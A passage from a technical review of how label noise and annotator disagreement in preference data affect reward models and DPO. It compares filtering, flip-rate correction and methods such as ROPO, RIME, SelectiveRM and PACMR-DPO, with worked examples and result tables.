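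When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, where the win rate stayed above one half, but training on completely random labels made the model worse.

The team also tried two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Raising β, which holds the model nearer to its starting point, generally didn't help. Increasing the dropout rate, which is the share of the network that training switches off at random, made the results significantly worse.

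At equal noise rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same amount of harm, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion only covers noise like theirs, where the better response is still more likely to be labelled as preferred in every pair. When Xu and colleagues instead reversed every label in some regions of the data, plain DPO was barely better than chance at recognising good responses at 40% noise.

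Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also found that the harm from wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled, not just how many. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest score margins or those with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated the average score gap between better and worse responses, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. This result needs confirmation because a simple linear model would predict the opposite, since large-margin pairs normally have the most influence on the fitted scores.

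### Why the filter missed random flips

Gao and colleagues then tested whether filtering could repair the damage. Their filter converted each pair's gold score gap into a confidence, σ(gap), and kept only pairs above a threshold. Each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost another 20% of the data. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39, removed more than half.

Filtering at a threshold of 0.8 raised the win rate for the two kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs, on both tasks and at every noise rate, even though the team didn't replace the lost data. A threshold of 0.99, which requires a gap of 4.6, left so little data that performance suffered. Filtering didn't help against random flips.

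As in the example with 500 easy and 500 hard pairs, the explanation is that the filter measured the size of the reward gap, not whether the gap agreed with the label. In the formula for confidence, the "preferred" response must mean the one with the higher reward, not the recorded winner. If it had meant the recorded winner, a threshold of 0.5 would have removed every wrong label, since the gold model's ranking defined which labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, and that the rate of random flips stays the same at every threshold.

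This kind of filter can work on close-pair noise without using the labels. In the dialogue task with 30% noise under the logistic rule, a pair at the 0.8 threshold, where the gap is 1.39, has a 21% chance of a wrong label. Pairs with larger gaps have a smaller chance, so every pair above the threshold is less likely than average to be mislabeled.

The experiment probably overstates how well this would work in practice, because the same gold reward model defined the right labels, chose which pairs to keep, and judged the trained models. No developer has a model that is right by definition, and anyone who did could use it to relabel the data. Gao and colleagues mention averaging several models as a practical way to estimate confidence, but they didn't test it.

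A filter based on disagreement could have caught many of the random flips, as it did in the example above. Some evidence suggests that disagreement can also reveal errors in real labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reversed the labels in two subsets of pairs that its metrics had flagged as mislabeled, then retrained the reward model, and performance on the validation set improved. Reversing mostly correct labels should have made performance worse, so many of the original labels were presumably wrong.

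### Filtering and correction on unaltered labels

Few experiments compare filtering with correction on a dataset's own errors. The benchmark by Yeh and Li comes close, although they designed it to compare 13 data-cleaning methods with one another. Their most reliable method used a committee of six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them preferred the response labeled as worse. They also trained Llama-3-8B with rDPO on the uncleaned data, so filtering can be compared with correction. The figures are average scores from a reward model outside the committee.

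| Training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, after committee filtering | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, all pairs | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |

Filtering performed best on all four datasets, and rDPO did worse than plain DPO on all of them. The result for filtering is fairly solid, since GPT-4o also judged the responses and rated those from the model trained on filtered data as good as or better than those from plain DPO on 65% to 77% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

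The result for correction is much weaker. The paper's hyperparameter tables don't give the flip rate that rDPO used, and setting that rate too high for the data can by itself make the model worse than no correction. A fair test would have tuned the flip rate as carefully as the cleaning methods, some of which Yeh and Li reported at the best of four removal rates. The CleanRM experiments, which used simulated errors, showed no such clear difference between correcting and selecting.

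Filtering also has the advantage of removing pairs that are bad for reasons other than a flipped label, which correction cannot do with any choice of ε. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had marked as unreliable and found many poor prompts: bare greetings, vague questions, and requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text, so neither response is good and the label means little. Correction with a single flip rate keeps these pairs and treats their labels like any others.

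Reversing the labels of the suspect pairs doesn't solve this problem, and it makes any correct labels among them wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels that the committee rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.18, while removing the same pairs raised it to 8.48. HH-RLHF was the only dataset where reversal improved on the uncleaned data, reaching 7.01, and even there removal did slightly better.

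### When is neither needed?

A developer can also keep every label and train with the ordinary loss. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, and that probability is below one half, the noise weakens preferences without reversing them. Ordinary training can then be enough for a developer who has plenty of data and needs only the right ranking.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy they had without the added flips. Their predicted probabilities moved towards one half without crossing it, as the theory predicts.

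The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because random guessing also gets half the pairs right. If a model's original accuracy were 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. The lowest figure, for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, may therefore be close to chance. On UltraFeedback and the LMSYS arena data, every model kept at least 92% of its original accuracy, which preserves much more of the signal.

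Shen and colleagues also found that label noise can improve a reward model's calibration, which could count against correcting for the noise. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error, the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had evidently been overconfident, and the flips made its predictions more moderate. A correction that made them more extreme again might bring back some of the overconfidence.

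Label noise can do a good deal of damage to a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. When Wu randomly flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters fell by only 0.9 points. But its preferences differed from those of the model trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs. This model's average score gap halved at a flip rate of 16%, and that of a model with 2 billion parameters halved at 33%. In theory, a flip rate of ε multiplies small gaps by about 1 − 2ε, which would halve them at 25%, between the two measured values.

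Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Smaller gaps between scores can't explain this alone, because the choice depends only on which response ranks first. The flips must also have damaged the rankings, as they can in a finite dataset. A developer would have had trouble noticing the damage, since every corrupted reward model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates increased.

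How much data is enough to protect the rankings depends partly on how clearly the model distinguishes the cases. Im and Li analyse this for DPO and related losses when training stops after a limited number of steps. In their theory, each prompt has one of two possible one-token answers as the right one. The model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each right answer. If the clusters are far enough apart, the test error stays near zero as long as

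ε ≤ ½ − constant · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and k measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With enough data, the ordinary loss can tolerate a flip rate close to one half. Looser clusters need more data to tolerate the same flip rate. Clusters with k = 0.5 need about six times as many examples as clusters with k = 2, because the factor (2 + k)/k is 5 for the former and 2 for the latter.

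For loose or poorly separated clusters, Im and Li find that N has to grow at least in proportion to 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same (1 − 2ε)² factor appears in the bound for rDPO, so correction apparently doesn't remove the need for extra labels when some are flipped. It changes what the model learns from the labels, because training targets the true gaps instead of the shrunken ones.

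Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B with sets of statements that Anthropic wrote to evaluate model behaviour. One set concerned willingness to make "acausal trades", an idea from decision theory about cooperating without any contact, and another concerned a desire to remove safety precautions. The average representations of the two kinds of statement within a set were more than three times as far apart for acausal trades as for safety precautions, and accuracy on the acausal-trade set held up at higher flip rates. The separation for safety precautions also varied by model, from 3.3 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 5.1 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in that model's instruction-tuned version. Robustness to flips increased in the same order.

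These results, which Im and Li published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, suggest a quick check before training, which is to measure how far apart the model's representations of preferred and rejected responses are. If they are well separated, the ordinary loss may be enough. If not, Im and Li recommend a noise-aware method such as Dr. DPO.

The check is limited because the theory concerns only which answer the model prefers, not by how much, and because long responses to open-ended questions are harder to separate than two fixed answers. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold for flip rates that vary between examples, with the average rate in place of ε, but the average can't safely replace ε when the rate depends on the content. In the earlier example with three responses, the average flip rate was only 27%, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry model still ranked the wrong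 response first.

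## When can filtering and correction be combined?

A developer can filter a dataset and then correct the loss for the errors that remain. But filtering changes the flip rate, so the developer has to estimate it again afterwards. The same applies to relabelling with a method like PerpCorrect, which leaves some wrong labels of its own.

### The flip rate after filtering

Suppose annotators flipped 25% of the labels in 1,000 pairs, and a filter removes 60% of the flipped pairs and 10% of the correct ones.

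| | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| Removed | 75 | 150 | |
| After filtering | 675 | 100 | 12.9% |

If the developer keeps correcting at the old rate of 25%, the correction is too strong. Where 80% of people truly prefer A, 72% of the remaining labels favour A, and backward correction raises that to 95%. Where more than 84% of people prefer A, the corrected target is above 100%, so the score gap grows until training stops.

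If the correction uses the right flip rate, correcting the filtered data can work better than correcting the original data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for rDPO implies that n pairs with flip rate ε are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs. By this estimate, which is calculated from an upper bound rather than measured, the original dataset is worth 250 clean pairs and the filtered one 427.

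The same arithmetic can be used to check whether a filter removes too much. A dataset is worth (correct − flipped)² / total clean pairs. Suppose a filter removed 60% of the flipped pairs and 40% of the correct ones from a dataset of 1,000 pairs. The flip rate would fall from 25% to 18%, but the 550 remaining pairs would be worth only 223 clean ones, compared with 250 for the unfiltered dataset. So if the developer is going to correct the loss, a lower flip rate doesn't prove that the filter helped.

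Combining filtering and correction also works well for the previous section's task of estimating how often the shorter answer is better, where the true rate is 90%. The filter lowers the flip rate from 20% to 5.9%. Correcting the remaining labels for a 5.9% flip rate removes the bias that filtering leaves, and the random error is smaller than with correction alone.

| Labels collected | Correction | Filtering | Both |
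|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 points | 6.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 4.7 points | 0.5 points |

Correcting the filtered labels at the old rate of 20% would give an estimate of 109%. The example is also close to a best case, because it assumes the reward model's mistakes are randomly distributed across pairs.

### The flips that survive

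The flipped labels that a real filter misses are mostly on hard pairs, where the wrong label looks plausible. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs are easy and half are hard, every pair has a right answer, and 25% of the labels in each half are flipped. The filter still removes 60% of the flipped labels and 10% of the correct ones overall, but it works much better on the easy pairs.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
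|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels removed | 90% | 30% |
| Correct labels removed | 2% | 18% |
| Pairs left | 380 | 395 |
| Flip rate afterwards | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Target after correcting at 12.9% | 1.13 | 0.88 |

Both targets should be 1. The filter has turned uniform noise into pair-dependent noise, so a single noise rate is no longer right for every pair. Even the correct average rate is too high for the easy pairs and too low for the hard ones.

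A strict filter can remove the labels that correction needs. If the developer drops every pair on which a reward model disagrees with the label, the remaining labels are wrong exactly where the model is wrong. Correction relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh the flipped ones. But a reward model that misjudges one sarcastic answer will probably misjudge others, and the filter will have removed the correct labels for those pairs. A filter that drops only the pairs with the strongest disagreement keeps some of these labels for correction to use.

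### Ways to combine them

The safest approach is to remove labels whose errors don't depend on the content of the pair, such as spam and labels from annotators who failed attention checks, and then correct for the remaining noise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels come from people who clicked at random, and the other annotators have a flip rate of 10%. The overall rate is 18%. Removing the random labels leaves 800 with a rate of 10%, and by the arithmetic above, the dataset's value rises from the equivalent of 410 clean pairs to 512. If the random clickers saw the same mix of pairs as everyone else, removing them doesn't make the noise more uneven. The developer shouldn't identify these annotators by how often they contradict a reward model, because that would make the filter depend on content again.

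The developer should remove exact copies of a labelled pair, because a model memorises a repeated mistake more easily. But if two people labelled the same pair independently, the developer should keep both labels, even when they conflict, because the rate of conflict is evidence about the flip rate.

Another approach is to filter by content, audit a sample of what remains, and correct at the audited rate. If the true rate is 12.9%, an audit of 400 pairs will usually come within about three percentage points of it. In the example with easy and hard pairs, auditing 200 of each would be better because the two rates differ so much. If the rate is still uncertain after the audit, the lower estimate is again safer.

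*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes an audit of this kind. Its filter keeps a pair if two reward models agree with the label and reverses the label if they don't. The team sampled pairs from both groups and asked people to judge them. With two baseline reward models as the filter, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones. Agreement was higher for both groups with the team's own choice of models. If the human judges were always right, 29% of the labels the baseline filter kept would be wrong, and the kept set would still need a lot of correction. But as with any audit, some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

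The developer can also keep every pair and weight it by the estimated probability that its label is correct. Because nothing is removed, the original flip rate still applies. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the score gap that weighted DPO learns from unlimited data. If a share q of the labels favours A, then

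gap = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( weight of labels for A / weight of labels for B )

Under the formula, weights correct for flips only if they depend on the recorded label. In the earlier example, with a 90% preference for A and ε = 0.2, 74 of every 100 labels favour A, of which 72 are correct, and 26 favour B, of which 8 are correct. Giving every label a weight of 1 − ε = 0.8 leaves the estimated preference for A at 74%, because equal weights cancel. Labels for A should instead get a weight of 72/74, or about 0.97, and labels for B a weight of 8/26, or about 0.31. The weighted totals are then 72 and 8, which give the true preference of 90%.

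To calculate these weights, the developer needs ε and the true preference. The developer doesn't know the true preference, so has to use the model's current prediction instead. RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, does this and gives the rest of each pair's weight to the reversed label. *PLC-DPO* makes a firmer decision about each pair. After calibration, it uses the score gap between the model and its frozen copy to decide whether to treat the label as clean, flipped or tied.

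### How ROPO alternates training and filtering

*ROPO*, first released in 2024, filters during training and uses a loss that tolerates the flips that the filter misses. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded winner. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model with the loss 4α/(1 + α)² · [ DPO loss + α(1 − p) ].
2. Rank the pairs by their loss and remove the 20% with the highest values.
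3. For each removed prompt, have the model write several new responses. Pair each of them with each of the two original responses, label the original as better, and add the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.
4. Train on the new dataset and repeat.

The term 1 − p is the sigmoid loss, the simplest of the symmetric losses described earlier. In the main experiments α is 14, so this term dominates. The push towards the recorded winner falls from about 1.0 when p is 0.5 to 0.54 when p is 0.1, whereas under plain DPO it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The sigmoid loss does not need a flip rate, so the rate does not have to be estimated again after each round of filtering. However, this approach works only where most of the remaining labels are correct.

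The filtering step can be derived by giving every pair a weight between 0 and 1, requiring the weights to add up to 80% of the number of pairs, and choosing both the weights and the model to minimise the weighted loss. For a given model, the best weights are 1 for the 80% of pairs with the lowest loss and 0 for the rest. Alternating between choosing the weights and choosing the model can never raise the total loss, so its value converges. This argument doesn't prove that the removed labels are wrong, and it doesn't cover the new responses, which change the data between rounds.

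The new responses restore prompts that the filter would otherwise remove. For example, a prompt meant to teach the model not to discriminate between occupations may disappear only because someone mislabelled its responses. But the method assumes that even the worse of the two original responses is better than anything the model writes. That becomes less likely as the model improves, so this step can introduce new wrong labels.

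### Can the loss reveal which labels are wrong?

*ROPO* argues that the plain DPO loss is bad at separating correct labels from flipped ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response in two pairs, annotators flip 30% of labels, and one pair has a correct label and the other a flipped one. With unlimited data, DPO learns a probability of 54% for the better response. A correct label then has a loss of 0.62 and a flipped one 0.78. A model that hasn't finished training may easily be a few points off, and the order of the losses can reverse. The paper proves that the order is certain only if the model is within

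(1 − 2ε)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

of where it will settle, where P₁ and P₂ are the true preference probabilities for the better responses. In this example the limit is 4 percentage points. The sigmoid loss pushes the learned probability towards 100%, so there the model can be up to 50 points off.

The advantage comes from how the loss trains the model, not from how it ranks the pairs. Both losses decrease as the model scores the recorded winner further above the other response, so for any given model they rank the pairs in the same order, and filtering by either would remove the same 20%. During training, the sigmoid term moves the model's predictions further from one half, so a small error is less likely to change which response the model scores higher.

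The paper tested this on the TL;DR summaries with Llama-2-7B. After training with the ROPO loss, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels, compared with about 34% after plain DPO. If a fifth of all labels were flipped, removing those pairs would lower the flip rate to 10% with ROPO and to 16.5% with DPO, though 40% of the labels removed with ROPO would be correct. The theorem treats the majority's choice as the correct label, so the filter will also tend to remove sincere minority preferences.

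### ROPO's results

The main experiments flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with reference answers. With Mistral-7B on TL;DR, raising the share of flipped labels from 0% to 40% lowered ROPO's win rate from 79.0% to 75.8%, plain DPO's from 63.0% to 49.6%, and rDPO's from 62.4% to 52.6%.

ROPO was 16 points ahead of DPO even with no added flips. The paper takes this as evidence that the dataset itself contains many errors, but the new responses could also explain some of the gap. With 20% of labels flipped, training for three passes over the data instead of one raised ROPO's score from 68.8% to 77.8% and lowered DPO's from 56.8% to 48.6%.

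The paper also tested ROPO's parts by adding them one at a time, using Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback.

| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| ROPO loss | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
| ROPO loss and filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
| ROPO loss, filtering and new responses | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

In the table, the new loss adds more to the win rate than filtering does, although the text describes filtering as the most effective part. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds 1.7, while the new responses lower the win rate by 0.4. At 20%, the loss again adds about twice as much as filtering. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one point, and filtering's contribution could be partly chance. The table also has no row for filtering without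 the new loss, so it can't show whether combining the two works better than filtering alone.

ROPO always removes a fixed share of the data, which the paper lists as a limitation. Removing 20% or 30% of the pairs worked better than removing 10%, but doing so with a much cleaner dataset would discard mostly correct labels. In the FA-DPO tests, where the flips depended on content, ROPO was only about two points more accurate than plain DPO when 40% of the labels were flipped.

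### RIME: keep, drop or reverse

Several other methods also decide during training how much to rely on each label. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. It sorts the labels by their loss, which is higher the more strongly the reward model contradicts the label. It keeps labels whose loss is below a lower threshold, reverses those above an upper threshold, and drops those in between. It then trains with the ordinary loss, without modelling label flips.

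The lower threshold depends on how well the model fits the trusted labels. If the highest loss on a trusted label is 0.1, the model gives every trusted label a probability of at least 90%. If one of those labels were reversed, its probability would be below 10% and its loss at least 2.35. RIME sets the lower threshold at this minimum loss plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks during training. The upper threshold is fixed at 6.9, so RIME reverses a label only if the model gives it a probability of less than one in a thousand.

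A filter that relies on the model being trained needs that model to be reasonably accurate from the start. RIME therefore uses a "warm start", in which, before training on any preferences, the reward model learns to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME's parts separately with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Parts in use | Walking robot, return | Button-pressing robot, success |
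|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 22% |
| Dropping and reversing | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start | 483 | 26% |
| Warm start and reversing | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 693 | 51% |
| All three | 741 | 80% |

On the button-pressing task with the warm start, reversing labels adds 9 points, dropping them adds 26, and doing both adds 54. This is more than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because dropping doubtful labels makes the model better at identifying which ones to reverse. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and the full method has a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, so the size of the extra gain is very uncertain. With 10% of labels flipped, every version succeeded about 90% of the time or more, which left little room for improvement.

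RIME also did well in a small test with people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written. The robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed one trained with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on.

### SelectiveRM: leaving out labels that don't fit

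SelectiveRM (Pan and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses single responses and optimal transport, like the team's later method CleanRM, but it matches the recorded labels to the model's own predictions and doesn't estimate flip rates. The penalty for a match again includes the distance between the two texts. If a response is labeled bad while the model predicts high scores for similar texts, every available match for that label has a high penalty.

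SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the labels, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match all of them, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM leaves out the labels that match worst and trains on the rest, repeating the matching at every training step. Pan and colleagues found that the best κ is roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs to estimate how many labels are wrong, though only to decide how many to leave out.

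They simulated label errors in the same three datasets as for CleanRM and again measured R².

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Best rival that models the noise | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| Match all labels, using text distance | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Leave some labels out, without text distance | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
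| SelectiveRM (both) | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Leaving labels out helped more than using text distance on all three datasets, and using both was best. On HelpSteer, the gain from using both was much smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two parts seem to fix many of the same errors. The version without text distance is puzzling because, if its cost ignores the text, nothing ties a label to its own response, and the model shouldn't be able to learn which responses are good. The description of this test probably leaves something out.

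Pan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's error against the true labels. Part of this limit depends on the noise that remains among the selected responses, which should shrink as SelectiveRM leaves out more wrong labels. But this limit covers only the selected responses, so it provides no assurance about the kinds of response that the method tends to exclude. Pan and colleagues note that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with the labels of similar responses than wrong labels are. If annotators make the same mistake about every response of a certain kind, the wrong labels will be consistent with each other.

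The finished assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, scored higher on safety tests with SelectiveRM than with the ordinary reward model. Its score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench and by more on FFT, from 0.217 to 0.268.

### PACMR-DPO: learning the weights

Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. A small neural network calculates this weight from the difference and the sum of the two responses' scores. They use a noise model that includes flipped labels to work out what form good weights should take, but the method does not estimate a flip rate.

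The weights have to come from something other than the noisy labels. Earlier methods of this type, known as meta-learning, choose weights that make the model do well on a small set of clean labels. PACMR-DPO instead machine-translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. It makes a trial update with the current weights and checks whether the model prefers the same response for both versions of the prompt. The check uses only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident. The weighting network then adjusts the weights to make the preferences more consistent.

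A model's preferences can be consistent but wrong. A model that always prefers the longer response will do so however the prompt is worded, because the method doesn't change the responses. The proof that the weights can recover the clean solution assumes clean labels in place of the consistency check, so it doesn't show whether the check is good enough.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B with randomly flipped labels. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses with plain DPO's on 800 prompts, and the table shows how often each method won. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so a method can win less than half the time and still be ahead of DPO.

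| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped | HH-RLHF, 20% flipped | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 41.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight, equal to p | 55.0% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 37.5% |
| Weights learned from clean labels | 52.8% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 39.0% |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 40.6% |

The fixed weight in the third row is the model's own probability, p, for the recorded winner. If training treats this weight as a constant, each pair's gradient is scaled by p(1 − p), as with the sigmoid loss. As expected, the row's results are close to those of Dr. DPO, which also weights pairs by a power of p. Learning the weights improved on the fixed one by 3 to 12 points in these four tests. With 30% of labels flipped, it gained 10 points on HH-RLHF and nothing on TL;DR.

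The learned weights separate flipped labels from correct ones only when there aren't too many flips. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. PACMR-DPO still beat plain DPO at that noise level, winning 41% of comparisons and losing 17%, but the other methods in the table beat plain DPO by similar margins. Some of the benefit must come from something other than identifying flips.

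Clean labels were no better than the consistency check overall. On TL;DR, they gave a slightly higher win rate when 40% of labels were flipped, but a much lower one when 20% were flipped. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare filtering alone, a flip-rate correction alone, and both together on the same preference data. *ROPO*'s component test doesn't include filtering alone, and it uses a symmetric loss, not one based on a flip rate. SelectiveRM's test covers every combination of its two parts, but neither part corrects for flips. The PACMR-DPO experiments don't include a filter.

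Cheng and colleagues come closest, in comparing RIME with other robust training methods. They trained robots with 30% of the labels flipped and averaged results over five runs. One method, ADT, removes the labels with the highest loss. Another uses mean absolute error, which is equivalent to the sigmoid loss when there are two possible labels.

| Training | Walking, return | Button pressing, success | Hammering, success |
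|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 431 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Symmetric loss only | 453 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Filtering only (ADT) | 572 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Filtering did better than the symmetric loss on all three tasks, but results varied so much between runs that only a large difference would be meaningful. No one tested the two methods together. Each method also learned from somewhat different pairs, because the robots selected which of their own clips would be compared.

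A proper test would train the same language model on the same human labels in four ways: with neither method, with filtering only, with correction only, and with both. Each run that uses correction would need a flip rate estimated from an audit of its own training data. A fifth run would use both methods but keep the flip rate from the unfiltered data, to show how much harm comes from skipping the second estimate.

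## What if annotators disagree for good reasons, or are wrong together?

Corrections and filters usually rely on the assumptions that each pair has one true label and that annotators choose it more often than not. The first assumption fails when people want different things from an assistant, and the second fails when most annotators make the same mistake.

### How a minority disappears

Suppose 60% of people prefer A because it is short, 40% prefer B because it explains more, and nobody makes mistakes. Two annotators then disagree about the pair 48% of the time. A developer who puts this figure into the earlier formula for independent mistakes, 2ε(1 − ε), gets ε = 0.4. Backward correction at that rate gives

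(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 1

so the model learns that everyone prefers A. The correction formula has no objection to a 60–40 split and would have left it alone at ε = 0. The damage comes from counting the minority as errors.

Filtering by agreement usually deletes the pair instead, because five annotators all agree on it only 9% of the time. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs therefore learns very little about questions that divide people.

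### What annotators disagree about

How common such splits are depends on why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators chose different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Three of the researchers read 50 of the counted pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, and the table shows the main ones.

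| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair of responses and all be right. In one pair, for example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response had 356 words while the other had 53.

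The last row comes closest to label noise, because some annotators may have missed an error that others noticed. But it can't be used to estimate the flip rate, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. If an annotator chose at random between a long and a short response, the choice would look like a preference about length. The researchers concluded that individual tastes influence over 75% of disagreements, but some of those disagreements may also involve mistakes.

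Standard reward models' scores barely reflect these splits. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. Using a small score gap to detect disagreement did slightly worse than chance on both datasets. A filter that drops pairs with small gaps would therefore keep most of the contested ones.

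AI judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a widely used judging prompt produced a winner for 74% of the contested pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Many of the experiments in earlier sections relied on AI judges, so a method that ignored real differences between people wouldn't necessarily have scored lower.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The developer trains on everyone's feedback, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

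In this example, suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. Mentioning it helps by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels go against it. If the developer mistakes the other 20% of labels for flipped ones, backward correction raises the share against mentioning the grant from 80% to 100%, which erases the low-income students' preference from the data.

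Even without correction, the labels don't show how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons cover all pairs equally, a Bradley-Terry reward model still ranks responses by total wins, as in the earlier example with three responses. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In the grant example, for instance, if low-income students gained 2 points instead of 10, mentioning the grant would lower the average benefit by 0.4, but every label would stay the same.

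Hidden context doesn't harm the ranking if it adds independent random amounts, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, to the value of every response. A tired annotator's errors might fit this description, but preferences about length or refusals don't, because they affect some responses much more than others.

The paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

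P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part of the logistic function. A developer can then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses accounts for. A low value suggests that something unrecorded is influencing the labels.

HH-RLHF is a natural test because annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Two annotators can follow their instructions and still disagree about a dangerous question, with one favouring a helpful answer and the other a refusal. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture.

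Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A standard model trained on the mixture did so 25.1% of the time. Their second version, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so 32.1% of the time. When they instead ranked responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted range, which penalises answers that some annotators would hate, the rate fell to 13.4%. This ranking was 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

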